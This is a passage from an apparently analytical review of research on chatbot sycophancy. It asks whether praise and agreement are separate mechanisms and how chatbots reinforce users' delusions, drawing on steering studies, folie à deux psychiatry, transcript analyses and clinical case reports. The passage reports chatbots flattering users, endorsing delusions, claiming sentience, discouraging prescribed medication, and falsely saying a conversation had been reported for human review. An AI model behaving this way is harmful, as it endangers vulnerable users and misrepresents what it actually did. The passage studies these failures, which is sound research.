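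The answer may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two had a cosine of 0.84, and a vector made for one worked about as well on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11 and the vectors transferred poorly. Agreement may therefore be one behaviour in some models and two in others. This makes it harder to extend results on arithmetic to delusions, which are neither textbook facts nor matters of taste.

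### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that different kinds of sycophancy are different mixtures of traits from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six main traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and 24 narrower ones. Adding gentleness and dependence and subtracting diligence should make a model accept even obvious falsehoods with little comment. Adding social self-esteem and patience and subtracting modesty should produce strategic agreement combined with praise. If this is right, flattery and agreement could share some traits and differ in others, and whether they are one disposition would have no yes-or-no answer.

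So far this is a hypothesis. Jain and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a sycophancy vector and a vector for each of the six main traits, in four models with at most 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy aligned most closely with extraversion. It showed little or no relation to conscientiousness, although the example in their summary includes low conscientiousness. It was also related to honesty-humility. They attribute this to modesty increasing sycophancy, yet the mixture that should produce praise subtracts modesty. They did not test the narrower traits or steer with any of the mixtures.

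The same team's follow-up, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), provides more evidence. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and had it respond as someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. A model judge that saw only the replies classified 57.8% of them correctly, while a simple classifier that used Gemma's activations separated all three types perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The classifier could have been detecting the personality instructions, so the researchers also tried situations without them, and accuracy was still 96.7%. They acknowledge that this result might also reflect the wording of the situations.

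All three modes also shared one dominant direction and differed only in weaker ones. The shared direction may reflect a common tendency, but it could also just be agreement, since every mode, including the flattering one, is a reason for agreeing. In that case, it would be consistent with Vennemeyer's finding that praise without agreement has its own direction.

### Measuring praise on its own

Most of Vennemeyer's harder tests concern agreement, because no good test of praise existed at the time. The team has since built one. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure how much a reply's praise exceeds what the user has earned. A model judge rates the strength of the praise in each sentence, and the ratings are added up. The amount the user has earned depends on d, the quality of the contribution minus what one would expect from that person, both on a scale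 from 0 to 1:

earned praise = 3.2 × σ(−1.3 + 4.2d)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the numbers to their own judgments of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replies. If an engineer with an expected score of 1 solves a school sum, d is 0 and the earned praise is about 0.7. If a five-year-old with an expected score of 0.1 solves it, d is 0.9 and the earned praise is about 3. Praise with a strength of 1.5 would be excessive for the engineer but not for the child.

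Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 30B in between. It was most common on questions with no clear right answer. The rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on economics. Models also praised meaningless statements. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to "the universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" by calling the tension between "jumble" and "balance" interesting.

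These results show a weakness in the earlier steering experiments. The "you are" test measured praise of the user as a person, but most excessive praise was for the user's answer or argument, and much less was for the person. Praise of the person is also the easiest kind to separate from agreement. A model can easily call someone brilliant while correcting their arithmetic, but it is harder to call a theory profound without seeming to endorse it. For a user with a home-made theory of encryption, the difference between praise and endorsement may be slight.

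Vennemeyer and colleagues regard praise and social sycophancy, which includes emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, as the same underlying tendency to flatter and affirm, with praise as the explicit form. This seems at odds with their earlier title. They also repeat that praise and agreement have separate mechanisms, so by a single tendency they presumably mean a broad category of behaviour, not one direction in the activations.

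The paper's own data give this view limited support. The paper tested how well measures of social sycophancy could identify replies that people had judged excessively praising. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, validation scored 0.481, framing 0.487 and indirectness 0.732, while the paper's own measure scored 0.912. If one tendency produced all of these behaviours, one would expect validation to predict praise at least a little. However, the comparison covers replies from only two models, and models that validate more could still praise more on average. The framing result is also hard to apply to delusions, because the paper describes framing here as language that presents the user positively rather than as accepting the user's premises.

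Users also respond differently to praise than to agreement. In the validation of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people who rated a chatbot higher for uncritical agreement also tended to rate it as more empathetic (a correlation of 0.34). Obsequiousness had no clear relation to empathy and was associated with lower trust. A user might therefore recognise flattery as insincere but still mistake agreement for understanding.

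### From sums to delusions

These steering experiments used arithmetic, simple facts, opinions and false presuppositions, but no delusions. The Denver airport question comes closest in content, but its user is "really not sure", whereas a delusion is a fixed belief. The main datasets also contain only explicit agreement, while *Lost in Delusion* points to premise acceptance as a particular problem in delusional conversations.

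Nobody seems to have published a direction for delusion validation and compared it with one for praise. The obvious way to do this would be to copy the design of the toy table, taking messages from deluded users and writing replies with and without praise, both accepting and not accepting the belief. Persecutory beliefs would suit this well, since a reply can easily confirm that the neighbours are listening without complimenting anyone. Delusions of grandeur would be unsuitable because praise and validation overlap there.

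The nearest existing work is by Lu and colleagues, who looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its usual character as a helpful assistant. They computed vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted their average from the vector for the model's default behaviour. They set a limit on how far the activations could drift from the assistant end of this "Assistant Axis". In one test conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was conscious and mentioned family members were worried. The model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and later called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, the model hedged and stopped reinforcing the belief.

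One conversation with a simulated user does not show that the limit fixed a single disposition behind praise and delusion validation, even though "pioneer" is both. Lu and colleagues did not measure praise separately. With the limit in place, models also gave almost 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to draw them out, so the limit affects far more than sycophancy.

### How one cause could control separate directions

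Even if praise and agreement have separate directions, and suppressing one leaves the other unchanged, a single shared mechanism could still control both.

Suppose an early layer of the toy model computes a number p for how much the user seems to want approval, and later layers set the first activation to 1 + 3p and the second to 1 + 2p. The model gives the plain correction when p is 0, at (1, 1), and praises and agrees when p is 1, at (4, 3). Adding (3, 0) in a later layer would change only the praise, and removing the praise direction there would leave agreement intact, so the behaviours would appear separate in both of Vennemeyer's tests. But anything that lowers p, including training, would reduce both praise and agreement.

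Their method would probably miss such a cause. They wrote the compliments into the replies themselves and compared replies with and without them. Whatever the model had inferred about the user from the message would be much the same in both groups, so the subtraction would cancel it out.

Some evidence suggests that such general causes exist. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) steers models along a direction for arousal, the intensity of an emotion. More arousal made them refuse fewer harmful requests and agree more often with users' opinions, two behaviours that researchers usually study separately. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with vectors for critical roles, which were not designed to reduce sycophancy. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, such vectors reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a purpose-built vector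 did, despite pointing in a largely unrelated direction. Two directions can therefore affect the same behaviour without being closely aligned.

The best candidate for the cause of excessive praise is the model's inference about what the user wants. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to otherwise identical messages, excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% in GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% in Qwen3 30B. They suggest that models may treat the question as a sign that the user wants reassurance. The same inference could plausibly make a model more likely to confirm a false belief, but they didn't measure agreement in those replies.

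## The view that the conversation, not a trait, produces shared delusions

Some psychiatrists and AI researchers attribute shared delusions to the exchange between the model and its user, rather than to a property of the model such as separate directions for praise and agreement or a learned tendency to please. In their view, each message influences the next, so a belief can grow over a long conversation even if neither side would have arrived at it alone. They compare this to folie à deux, the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two closely connected people.

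### Folie à deux in psychiatry

The French physicians Lasègue and Falret coined the term in 1877. They set three conditions, which Bhutani and Huremovic (2021) summarise in *Folie a Deux*:

1. An active, more intelligent person imposes the delusion on a passive, less intelligent one.
2. The two live closely together without outside influence.
3. The delusion is fairly plausible and draws on shared experience, hopes and fears.

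According to *Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956), Lasègue and Falret thought the second person in a shared delusion was "absurdly credulous" rather than psychotic. That person often accepted the delusion only after an exhausting struggle to bring the first back to reason, and always recovered once the two lived apart.

In 1942, Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four subtypes.

| Subtype | How the second person comes to share the delusion | After separation |
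|---|---|---|
| Imposed | Accepts it from the first person with little resistance | Soon gives it up |
| Communicated | Accepts it after resisting for a long time | Keeps it |
| Simultaneous | Develops it at the same time as the first person | Not part of the definition |
| Induced | Already has delusions and adopts new ones from the first person | Not part of the definition |

Later reviews found that the second person was often less healthy than Lasègue and Falret had thought. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) compared 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005 with 61 from an earlier review. In 12 of the newer cases, the second person had another diagnosis, most often schizophrenia. Only five of the reports mentioned a passive personality. Social isolation was much more common, affecting 27 of the 42 newer pairs and 53 of the 61 earlier ones. All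 but one of the newer pairs belonged to the same nuclear family, but more than half were couples, so shared genes can't be the whole explanation.

Separation also seems less reliable as a cure than Lasègue and Falret believed. It was the only treatment for eight of the 42 second persons, and many received medication. These figures reflect doctors' choices, so they don't show whether separation alone would have worked. But Arnone and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which symptoms sometimes persisted after separation.

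Current manuals no longer list folie à deux as a separate disorder. The American manual, the DSM, called it shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and shared psychotic disorder in its fourth, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference. The fifth edition moved it to other psychotic disorders, as delusional symptoms in the partner of someone with delusional disorder. *Psychotische Störungen in der ICD-11* explains that the World Health Organization's ICD-11 merged the ICD-10 diagnosis of induced delusional disorder into delusional disorder.

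The evidence for all of this is weak. The literature consists almost entirely of case reports, according to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, and doctors are more likely to write up striking cases than ordinary ones. Menculini and colleagues (2020) found 834 records for their review, *‘Come share my world’ of ‘madness’*, but only nine papers qualified.

Case selection can also favour the classical picture. Arnone and colleagues included only reports that clearly distinguished the person who induced the delusion from the person who adopted it. That rule would exclude the mother and daughter in Bhutani and Huremovic's report. The daughter, a hospital patient, wanted the FBI to escort her out, and her mother insisted that someone had bugged the room. Control of the conversation shifted between them, and the doctors couldn't tell who had induced the delusion in whom.

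Even apparent recovery after separation may prove little. *Folie À Trois* (Zuckerberg, Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman with schizophrenia who believed that hospital staff were going through her belongings. Another patient befriended her, began to voice a similar belief, and stopped soon after the first woman went home. The doctors did not know the second patient's diagnosis and could not rule out that her own illness explained the belief.

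### How a belief could grow between user and chatbot

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chatbots and called the process bidirectional belief amplification. Users tend to give more weight to information that fits what they already think, and may come to see a fluent chatbot as a companion. Chatbots tend to agree, and they adapt to what the conversation already contains. Dohnány and colleagues argue that these tendencies together create risks that neither side would create alone.

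They simulated conversations in which the user's team had gone to lunch without them. The user wondered whether this was deliberate but admitted they might be overthinking it. An invented continuation shows how the loop could work:

1. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts and can be a sign of tension in a team. This is emotional validation with a small hint added.
2. The user now has a second opinion. Looking for signs of tension, they remember that two colleagues stopped talking when they walked in.
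3. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, which now contains two incidents and the word "tension". It agrees that there seems to be a pattern.
4. The user takes the pattern as established and asks who is behind it.
5. The chatbot suggests a colleague who might feel threatened by the user.

None of these replies is extreme. The model stays the same throughout the conversation, and only the text it responds to changes. The last reply accepts the user's premise, but the same model might have questioned it if the user had opened by asking who was plotting against them.

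Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. They gave the simulated users different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from one side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after controlling for the replying side's earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

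Paranoia can pass back and forth between two copies of a model, but as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, simulated users can reveal little about how people think. The simulations also can't show that the loop starts without an initial bias, because some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The chatbot in this account is already sycophantic, so the loop mainly explains how a modest trait in the model could have a large effect, rather than replacing that trait as an explanation. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users also became certain of false beliefs even though the chatbot's rate of sycophancy never changed.

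### Who influences whom in real conversations

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real transcripts. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated 390,447 messages. Most of the donors came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and the rest through media contacts. Ten had mainly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, and the other eight's models are unknown. Many believed in their chatbot's sentience or in pseudoscientific theories with mystical elements.

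A model judge marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. It marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how earlier delusional messages changed the log-odds of another one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For each speaker, the formula is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

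Here α is the speaker's starting level. One z is the remaining influence of the other side's delusional messages, and the other z is that of the speaker's own. Each β converts an influence into log-odds. Both influences are updated at every turn of the speaker:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here u is the number of new delusional messages from that source, and λ is the rate at which their influence fades. The influence halves every ln(2)/λ turns.

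| Direction of influence | β | Half-life in turns | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

For a typical participant, these estimates imply that a chatbot's first reply has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion if the user's message does not, and a 21% chance if it does. If the user's first message endorses a delusion, their second has a 16% chance of doing so again when the chatbot's reply also endorsed it, compared with 10% when the reply did not.

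When the user's second message contains no delusion, the chatbot's second reply still has a 21% chance of endorsing one if its first reply did, compared with 9% if it did not. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, because the user gives it a strong push and its own earlier replies keep the delusion going. For about a quarter of its messages, the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven.

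They found that chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users than the reverse, but a single delusional message has a larger total effect when it comes from the user. Summed over all later turns, a user's message raises the chatbot's log-odds by about 1.6, while one from the chatbot raises the user's by about 0.9. The chatbot's average influence on the user is still higher than the user's on the chatbot, partly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often, but the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap.

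A version of the model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo what users already believe, but it shows prediction rather than cause, since something else, such as the topic, could affect both the chatbot and the user. Mehta and colleagues note that deliberately drawing people into delusions to test the cause would be unethical.

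The labelling method may also exaggerate the links. The judge labelled each message with the previous three as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional. About a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not delusional according to most of the human raters.

Another weakness of the self-influence estimates is that the starting level α varies between participants but not between a participant's conversations. Someone might discuss a secret theory of physics in one conversation and recipes in another. The first would contain many delusional messages and the second none, and the only way to account for that difference in the model would be as messages influencing later ones. Some of the flywheel effect could therefore just be people staying on a topic.

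If the effect is real, it weakens the case for a single tendency to please. Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy as the combination of chatbots mirroring users and reinforcing their beliefs. On average, both mattered less than the chatbot's consistency with itself. Training a model to depend less on the user's approval might leave that consistency unchanged.

### Continuing a story

One explanation for this consistency is role-play, by which Dohnány and colleagues mean a model's ability to take on a character or style that suits the conversation so far. The idea comes from earlier work by Murray Shanahan, one of their co-authors, and others. A model may be continuing the text in the way that fits best, as Batista and Griffiths suggested for ordinary confirmation. If a conversation reads like a spy thriller, the most natural continuation is more spying, so a model could confirm a delusion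 because it fits the story, whether or not that pleases the user.

There is little direct evidence for this. Mehta and colleagues report that some of their conversations appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually became delusional in earnest, but they don't report how many. Their statistics can't show the change happening, because the judge was told not to count fictional, hypothetical or joking statements as delusional, so such a conversation would be counted only once the judge decided that the fiction had ended.

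When a user begins to doubt a delusion, a model that has mainly learned to please should agree with the doubt, while a model that is mainly continuing a story may make the doubt part of the plot, for example by explaining that the conspirators want the user to feel unsure. The self-influence in Mehta's data fits the story explanation better. But the data don't decide between the two, because a message that doesn't endorse a delusion doesn't necessarily express doubt and could just be a request for a recipe.

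### Where the comparison with folie à deux breaks down

Most comparisons with folie à deux cast the user as the person who introduces the delusion and the chatbot as the one who accepts it. In the imposed form of the disorder, the second person recovers after separation, while the first remains ill. A user who brought the delusion to the chatbot might therefore keep it after logging off. Recovery would be more likely if the chatbot had introduced the belief, perhaps by claiming to be conscious. The roles may also change during a conversation, as they did between the mother and daughter in hospital.

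A chatbot can share a delusion only if it can have beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues avoid the question of whether it can by using "belief" as shorthand for the model's capacity to play a character with beliefs. Even in this sense, a chatbot's beliefs are not very stable, because chatbots often abandon a position when challenged and users can start a new conversation at any time.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, conclude that the user and the chatbot share the form of a relationship rather than a belief. The chatbot's language implies that someone is present who understands and remembers, but they assume that nobody is. For some users, leaving then feels like abandoning someone, while staying means ignoring what the chatbot is. Such users may explain its lapses by deciding that its developers are suppressing it. This could help explain why delusions about sentient chatbots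 are so common in Mehta's sample, but the argument is philosophical and the paper includes no measurements to support it.

Like a sycophantic model, the compliant second person accepts what the other says, but the resemblance is limited. Lasègue and Falret's second person often resisted the delusion at first, and many of those in later reviews had illnesses of their own. In the communicated form, the second person also keeps the delusion when the first is absent, which a chatbot without stored memories cannot do. Isolation is a closer match, because a user who discusses a belief only with a chatbot has nobody else to question it, much like a couple with no visitors.

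This comparison does not obviously involve flattery. The second person accepts the delusion, but none of the classical conditions or subtypes requires that person to praise the first.

### Do chatbots differ from radio and television?

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, object that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a contemporary form. People with psychosis have long worked books, films and music into their delusions, and some have believed that radio or television was sending them personal messages. On this view, many of the people in the transcripts might have become deluded without a chatbot, but about something else.

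Heavy chatbot use could also result from illness. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes it as equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to chatbots more, which then worsens their condition.

The usual reply is that a chatbot responds to what the user says, and Carlbring and Andersson themselves concede that books and films do not converse. A viewer who thinks the newsreader is speaking to him in code gets the same news as everyone else, but if he tells a chatbot about the supposed code, it may help him decipher it. Augustin and colleagues call this process an amplification spiral. They propose that chatbots can help construct a delusion by copying the user's language, producing highly personal content and validating beliefs without testing them against reality. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*,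 also stress this constant feedback, but they make no causal claim.

Chatbots differ less from recommendation algorithms than from other older media, because the algorithms already respond to what a person watches or clicks. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* links these algorithms mainly to beliefs about surveillance. But chatbots use language in a way that invites people to see an intention behind the words.

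This reply explains how chatbots could be more dangerous than television, but not how much more. The best evidence that chatbots add to the danger is Mehta's finding that their messages help predict users' later messages. But no similar data exist for people who talked back to their televisions, and Mehta's sample includes nobody whose chatbot consistently challenged the delusion.

### What the view predicts

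If the conversation produces shared delusions, a chatbot should validate delusions more as the conversation gets longer, even when it doesn't flatter more. Each claim it confirms gives later messages something to build on. For example, once the chatbot has agreed that a user's colleagues are plotting, the user can ask about their motives, then their methods. A compliment about the user's insight adds no such claim, so a chatbot could flatter the user as much in its hundredth reply as in its first while confirming far more of the delusion.

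The content of a conversation should also matter, not just its length. A model should be more likely to validate the same message after a delusional exchange than after an equally long one about gardening. Researchers could also keep the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones. Validation should then fall if the flywheel effect is real, but change little if the model is only responding to what the user wants to hear.

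Flattery could still increase in some conversations, since a model may continue an admiring tone for the same reason that it continues a story. Persecutory delusions are the fairer test here too, because the supposed plot against the user can become more elaborate without the story portraying the user as more brilliant.

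## Do the two occur together in the transcripts of people who became delusional?

Flattery and delusion validation occur together in the transcripts that researchers have been able to study, sometimes in the same sentence. The largest collection comes from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues, examines these conversations. Mehta and colleagues used the same people's messages to estimate how user and chatbot influence each other.

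### How the researchers chose and coded the messages

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. They advertised it on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied more logs, and journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

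The remaining logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one person contributed 31% of all messages.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or chatbot might do. A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others. Six of the codes count as sycophancy, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages matched at least one of them. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%.)

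To check the judge, team members labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.613 among the humans and 0.566 between the judge and the human majority. Most of the judge's errors were false matches. It reported 299 matches in this sample, and the human majority rejected 116 of them.

| What the chatbot does | Average share of its messages | Judge's matches that the human majority confirmed |
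|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Gives a reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |

None of these codes measures flattery alone. The affirmation code covers praise such as "Great idea", reassurance about feelings and endorsement of the user's views, so it mixes flattery with emotional validation and agreement. Reflective summaries may involve none of the three.

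The grand significance code comes closest to flattery. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". This is also one of the least reliable codes. The judge's kappa with the human majority was only 0.24, and all three human raters did not agree on a match for any message in the sample. If only 4 in 13 matches were correct overall, the published 37.5% would shrink to about 12%. Thirteen messages are far too few for a proper correction, but the published figure is probably much too high.

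### Whether praise and endorsement coincide

The codebook uses the same message as an example of both grand significance and delusion endorsement. The message, which ends "You birthed the age of conscious emergence," fits both codes because it credits the user with a historic achievement and treats that achievement as real. Some of the overlap between the two codes therefore comes from how they are defined.

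The rates in the table can't show how much overlap remains. If affirmation and delusion endorsement were unrelated, about 19% of messages would contain both (0.65 × 0.294), and 65% of the messages endorsing a delusion would also affirm the user. If the two were linked, the overlap would be higher. Moore and colleagues estimated how often each code follows each of the others, but they show the results for praise and delusions only as colours in a chart of all the pairs.

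Figures are available for affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. But users' delusional statements were less than half as common as usual in those three messages. Romance was common in some logs and rare in others, so these multiples partly reflect differences between people rather than the effect of one message on the next.

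The researchers' summaries of the 19 logs suggest that flattery and delusion can come in either order. In one, the chatbot flattered the user extensively through long philosophical conversations, and the user soon believed that the two of them communicated by telepathy. In another, the chatbot gave a wrong explanation of physics, and the user concluded from it that they had invented a way to see into the future. In that summary, the flattery comes later, when the user decides to notify space agencies. Other summaries don't mention flattery, including one about a user who fell in love with a screenplay character the chatbot was playing.

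To see which behaviours went with longer conversations, the team fitted this equation separately for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over)

After a message with a given code, the rest of the conversation is on average e^β₁ times as long as after a message without it, so a β₁ of 0.7 means about twice as long. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Grand significance was among the seven codes most strongly linked to length. So both a form of praise and a form of delusional content go with longer conversations.

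But neither necessarily keeps people talking. Like Mehta's model, the equation doesn't account for differences between conversations. A single thousand-message conversation about cosmic destiny contributes hundreds of messages that match the grand significance code and have many more messages after them. That alone could produce the link. Moore and colleagues accept that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

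### Allan Brooks and the world-changing formula

Individual cases show more clearly what a chatbot praised and what it confirmed. The best documented is the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. He broke out of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole transcript.

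Adler ran the transcript through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's "uniqueness", so at least 75% must have done both. This overlap is not strong evidence of a link, because two unrelated behaviours with these rates would coincide in about 77% of messages anyway. With so few messages lacking either behaviour, the transcript can hardly show whether one depends on the other. Unwavering agreement also includes agreement with sensible remarks.

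ChatGPT reassured Brooks over fifty times that his discovery was real, according to a summary of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Brooks has since sued OpenAI. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) describes his complaint and six others filed in 2025, none of which a court had yet decided. Brooks alleges that he asked more than fifty times whether he sounded delusional and that ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely". When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it allegedly replied, "No, I’m not roleplaying".

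These answers could come from a tendency to please, if the model took his doubts as requests for reassurance, or equally from a tendency to continue the story. ChatGPT's later behavior also fits both explanations. Once Brooks had turned against the delusion, ChatGPT took his side and repeatedly told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability. The claim was what Brooks wanted to hear, and it also continued the story.

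Other explanations for the episode are harder to assess because the public accounts come from journalists, Adler and a lawsuit rather than from a clinical examination. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report on another ChatGPT user, warns that people whose delusions seem in press reports to come from nowhere may have had risk factors that only a careful clinical history would reveal. These could include lack of sleep, recent trauma, stimulants and a mild mood disorder.

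Of the six other lawsuits, four concern suicides and two concern delusions. One delusion suit alleges that ChatGPT called Jacob Irwin's theory of faster-than-light travel "groundbreaking" and "robust", words that both praise the theory and confirm it. The other alleges that ChatGPT impersonated divine entities and told Hannah Madden she was a "starseed".

Flattery can also accompany a persecutory delusion. Alex Taylor, who had schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Jutla and colleagues report that the chatbot called him "the voice they can't mimic". Police later shot him dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. The compliment cast him as a hero, though flattery was not part of the delusion itself, as it would be for someone who believed himself a genius.

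### Two patients whose doctors read the transcripts

Two published case reports combine a clinical examination with the patient's own chat logs. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of racing thoughts and euphoria. He had slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. He had talked at length with GPT-4o and gave his doctors the transcript.

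Much of what the chatbot told him was praise, such as that he had "a billion-pound brain" and might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also confirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening and advised him on how to promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it, partly because of a chatbot's advice.

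The chatbot's agreement had some limits. It told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked if he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted. It went on flattering him while doing this, which suggests that flattery and agreement do not always rise and fall together. But praising him also confirmed his belief in his own greatness, as praise usually does in delusions of grandeur.

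Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause. Just before the episode, the man had taken a large amount of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He was also dealing with gambling debts, stress at work and a parent's death a few years earlier. He improved under a care plan that banned ChatGPT. But he was also sleeping again, had stopped using drugs and took olanzapine for the first weeks, so his recovery is weak evidence of what the chatbot contributed.

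*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre and colleagues) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

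In this case, the published quotations contain reassurance and confirmation but hardly any praise, and the chatbot never calls her brilliant or chosen in them. A chatbot can apparently encourage a delusion without much flattery, although Pierre and colleagues quote only a few lines from long logs, and the rest may contain compliments. This case also best fits the idea of a model continuing a story, because she asked for magical realism.

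Ms. A had several other risk factors. She had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her delusions cleared up in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode developed largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

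Pierre and colleagues accept that this episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the logs that chatbots clearly helped her delusions form in the first episode. Both conclusions could be right, since someone who developed a delusion with a chatbot's help may not need that help to return to it.

### How common such cases are

The best clinical estimate comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, then read the matching notes of those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The notes of 28 patients (0.013% of the total) described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. Another 28 patients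 had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

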